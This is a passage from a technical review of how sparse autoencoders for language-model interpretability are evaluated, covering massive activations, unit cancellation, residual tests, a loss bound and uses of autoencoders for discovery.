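Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders, but this is true mainly of the soft-frozen decoder, whose patterns aren't very random. Each pattern must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. It can therefore become $0.8\,r+0.6\,u$, where $r$ is its random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$ that training prefers. If $u$ is the direction of a real feature, the pattern has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to that feature. Two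 unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity of around 0.02, so the pattern is a blurred version of the feature.

The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on variance explained and editing, so those tests detect some learning. Probing barely detects any, because among tens of thousands of units, one is likely to track sentiment by chance, even if its pattern is random. The useful measure is therefore how far a trained autoencoder outscores the frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests and explicitly not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

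### A direction that holds nearly all the variance

A language model's activations can have a few enormous entries, called massive activations, at a few positions in the text, often the first token. They seem to give the attention mechanism a default position to attend to, and many of them hardly depend on the input. They can put almost all the variance along one direction, the first principal component.

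Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show what this does to variance explained. Let $w$ be the share of the variance along the dominant direction. Let $U_1$ be the fraction of that variance that the autoencoder leaves unexplained, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained fraction of everything else. The squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so the total unexplained fraction is

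$$U=w\,U_1+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

In Qwen 2.5 7B, $w=0.99888$. The autoencoder rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $U_1$ is close to zero. It leaves 33% of the rest unexplained, but this gives only

$$U\approx 0.00112\times 0.33=0.00037,$$

or 99.96% of the variance explained. An autoencoder that rebuilt the dominant direction and nothing else would already score 99.89%.

Delisle and Tan use "content variance" to mean the variance outside the dominant direction. They trained TopK autoencoders with 64 active units on the middle layers of several models.

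| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |

Ranking these autoencoders by total variance explained would put Qwen's first, although it misses the most content.

The reconstructions miss a third of the content variance, but replacing Qwen's activations with them raised the loss by only 0.115 nats (units of the natural logarithm), from 2.51, an increase of less than 5%. "Content" here covers all variance outside one direction, so some of it may not reflect content. By Delisle and Tan's figures, about a quarter of the missing content variance comes from the 1.9% of tokens with unusually large activations.

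#### Important units that cancel each other

Massive activations also distort attempts to find the most important units. Researchers often measure a unit's importance by setting its activation to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the model's loss rises. In five of the models, Delisle and Tan found that 43 to 48 of the 50 most important units by this measure had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from another random start, compared with only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen units.

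The patterns $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ show how this can happen when the first entry is the dominant direction. Together, the two units rebuild $(2,0)$ exactly. Deleting both leaves an error of $(2,0)$, with a squared length of 4, but deleting only one leaves an error of $(1,3)$ or $(1,-3)$, with a squared length of 10. Each unit looks very important, but mostly because it cancels the other's second entry. A different pair, such as $(1,5)$ and $(1,-5)$, has the same sum, so there is no reason to expect another training run to produce the same two units.

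Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by deleting only the part of each important unit's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88–100% as much damage as deleting the whole unit.

A small penalty on the sum of activations nearly removes the problem. If we scale all patterns to length 1, the pair $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ needs activations that sum to about 6.3 to rebuild $(2,0)$, while the single pattern $(1,0)$ needs only 2. TopK limits the number of active units but not the size of their activations, so it penalizes neither option. In GPT-2, 6% of the top 50 units reappeared in another run without the penalty, and 95% did with it. The number of active units and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

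Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output afterwards. In Qwen, this reduced the unexplained content variance from 33% to 22% and the rise in loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Whenever a massive activation occurred, the original autoencoder had used about 63 of its 64 active units to represent the dominant direction. In the other models, the content error fell by less than 5%.

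For an existing autoencoder, a researcher can exclude from the ranking the units that partly align with the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the 50 top-ranked units. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen. With the corrected ranking, it worked in 9% of cases in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia 1.4B and 4% in Qwen. In Gemma 2 2B, it worked in about 65% of cases with either ranking.

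This problem is small in typical autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 collection, where Delisle and Tan found that the content error was only 2–5% higher than the total error. The ratio of content error to total error was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's developers had excluded extreme activations from training, and when Delisle and Tan also excluded them from the evaluation, the ratio fell to about 1.03. So anyone who reports variance explained needs to say how they normalised the activations and which tokens they left out.

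### What the residual contains

The reconstruction error may be harmless noise, or it may contain features that the dictionary lacks. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced this error with random noise of the same length and compared the effects on the model's predictions. The autoencoder's errors did more damage than the random noise, so their size alone does not explain their effect.

Also in 2024, Engels and co-workers used a linear map to predict a large part of the residual from the original activation. They took this as a sign that the autoencoder had not learned some features. For example, if a dictionary for the two bars, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, contains only the top bar, the residual of an image made from both bars is its bottom row, which a linear map can copy from the input.

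However, a predictable residual doesn't have to contain a missing feature. With both bars in the dictionary, the best reconstruction of the noisy image $(4,2,2,0)$ leaves the residual $(1,-1,1,-1)$, which is pure noise, yet a linear map can compute it from the input. And if an autoencoder returns every activation at 90% of its strength, the residual is one tenth of the input, so it is perfectly predictable even though no feature is missing. The linear test shows that the autoencoder failed to reproduce something that a linear map can compute from the input. Gurnee's test is needed to check whether that failure affects the model's output.

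O'Neill and colleagues tested whether autoencoders trained on a narrower subject leave less of a model's activations unexplained. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on one layer of each of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on general text. The medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variance, recovered more of the loss, and left a residual that was less predictable in the linear test. Their features included "taste sensations" and "infectious mononucleosis".

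Part of the gain is expected, because an autoencoder trained on medical text should fit medical text better. But the gain also suggests that some of the general autoencoders' residual consists of features that more units or more suitable data could recover. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's research, in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough but an autoencoder with 34 million units had features for only about 60% of them.

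### A bound on the model's loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal try to turn measurements of this kind into a guarantee about a model's expected loss on new text. They replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, call the resulting model a proxy, and ask whether it is similar enough to the original model to give a useful upper limit on the original's loss.

Before the test, they run the autoencoder on separate text and collect every unit that is ever among the 64 most active. The proxy can use only units from this pool. With high probability, the original model's expected loss $R$ then satisfies

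$$R\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{proxy}}+\hat\epsilon+\Delta\,\hat\eta+\text{sampling terms}.$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's average loss on the test text, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with unrestricted reconstructions. The term $\hat\eta$ is the fraction of test inputs that need a unit from outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The sampling terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of test sequences.

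The guarantee assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from the text of interest, and that the model, autoencoder and pool were fixed beforehand. It also requires a limit on the loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal impose one by averaging the model's probabilities with those of a uniform guess, so the bound applies to this smoothed loss. They count a bound as informative if it is below the loss of uniform guessing.

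This is a low bar. When reconstruction makes predictions worse on nearly every sequence, $\hat\epsilon$ is close to the proxy's loss minus the original's. With plenty of data and a complete pool, the bound is then about twice the proxy's loss minus the original's. It is below the loss of uniform guessing if

$$R_{\text{proxy}}<\tfrac12\,(R+R_{\text{uniform}}).$$

So the autoencoder passes if it removes less than half of the model's advantage over guessing. This is much like requiring a loss-recovered score above 50%.

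All three models tested, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, passed at the chosen layers, with between 2,000 and about 5,000 test sequences. They also passed under a stricter bound that allows for every possible pool of the same size. For Llama 3 8B, that bound was 16.46 bits, compared with 16.97 for guessing. In a separate test of eight Llama layers, layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 passed, but layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 would fail with any amount of test data. At layer 8, the proxy's top-ranked token never matched the original model's.

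Layer 16 fails narrowly. Its proxy loss and loss difference add up to 16.17 bits, which would pass, but about 5% of inputs needed a unit outside the pool, which raised the bound to 17.05. The earlier layers failed because their reconstructions were too poor. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that errors at those layers started larger and grew more as they passed through the rest of the network.

Nonnegative codes may still be able to represent early and middle layers. At layer 16, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's reconstruction raised Llama's loss by about 5.4 bits, while Delisle and Tan's autoencoder for layer 16 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B raised it by only 0.09 nats, or about 0.13 bits. The two studies used different text, but that hardly explains a 40-fold difference. Some of the damage may come from Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's choice to keep only the 64 largest activations, which is not necessarily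 how their published autoencoders were meant to work. Results for GPT-2 Small varied little between layers.

They also say that their guarantee is unrelated to whether the features are interpretable. Measuring the model's loss directly gives a tighter bound on that loss than the guarantee does. The guarantee is meant for judging the autoencoder, and the separate measurements are more informative for that than whether the bound is below the level of guessing.

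### Uses for an incomplete dictionary

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for using sparse autoencoders to discover the unknown, and they think critics have tested the autoencoders on the wrong tasks. They divide tasks by whether the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

Sparse autoencoders do poorly when the concept is already known. Kantamneni and co-workers compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the sparse code did no better than those that used the original activations. Wu and co-workers tested 500 concepts and found that simple prompting beat an autoencoder both at detecting a concept and at making a model write about it. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

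Reconstruction error helps explain the detection results. The code is computed from the activation, so it can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and an inexact code will usually contain less. Someone who already has labelled examples of the concept therefore has little reason to use the code.

But a classifier can only detect concepts that someone has already thought of. Peng and colleagues describe work that used an autoencoder to list thousands of candidate concepts in news headlines and then looked for ones that predict how many readers click. Similar work on congressional speeches looked for concepts that separate the parties, and one feature was active on complaints that Congress was failing to act. Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's research on which concepts a model represents while it does addition or plans the next line of a poem.

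This is a good argument for using features from an imperfect reconstruction, provided that someone checks the discoveries independently. If a feature leads a researcher to guess that headlines about protests attract readers, people can label new headlines and count the clicks without using the autoencoder. A wrong guess would fail this check. If a feature were missing, the researcher would miss one discovery, but that wouldn't make the others false.

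The same argument doesn't let a safety auditor who finds no feature for a dangerous topic conclude that the model knows nothing about it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name boroughs for which no feature was found. Claims about how a model does addition are also harder to check than claims about headlines, because checking how the model uses a concept requires further experiments on its activations.

The evidence that these codes are useful for discovery is newer and more limited than the evidence that they are poorly suited to detection and steering. Movva, one of the paper's two lead authors, also led the headline study, one of its two main positive examples. The paper acknowledges that newer methods are improving results on known concepts, so the difference in performance between the two kinds of task may not last.

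### Which failures come from nonnegativity?

Very few of these failures seem to come from the sign constraint on the code. The true strengths in the synthetic data were nonnegative, so the constraint did not rule out any correct values. TopK recovered nearly all of the equally common features while BatchTopK recovered three, though both had the same constraint, number of units and target sparsity. The difference must come from how they enforce sparsity and how training responds to it.

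The rare features are missing because the reconstruction objective weights each feature by its contribution to the variance. Removing the sign constraint wouldn't change those weights. The same objective produces the misleading 99.96% in Qwen, and any method that minimises squared error, including principal component analysis, would also concentrate on the dominant direction.

The units can cancel each other even though the code is nonnegative, because the dictionary's entries can be negative. A signed code would allow even more ways to rebuild the dominant direction. A penalty on activation size prevented most of the problem while keeping the code nonnegative.

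Sparsity and dictionary size affect how much content is lost. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2, an autoencoder with 64 active units left 14.9% of the content variance unexplained. Doubling the number of active units reduced this to 11.3%, and doubling the dictionary size instead reduced it to 13.1%. Neither change made the important units cancel each other less. About 65 units shared the dominant direction whether the dictionary was half the standard size, the standard size or twice the standard size.

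As described earlier, a nonnegative code needs two units to represent a quantity with two opposite ends. None of these studies tested signed codes, so they can't show how much this drawback contributes to their results.
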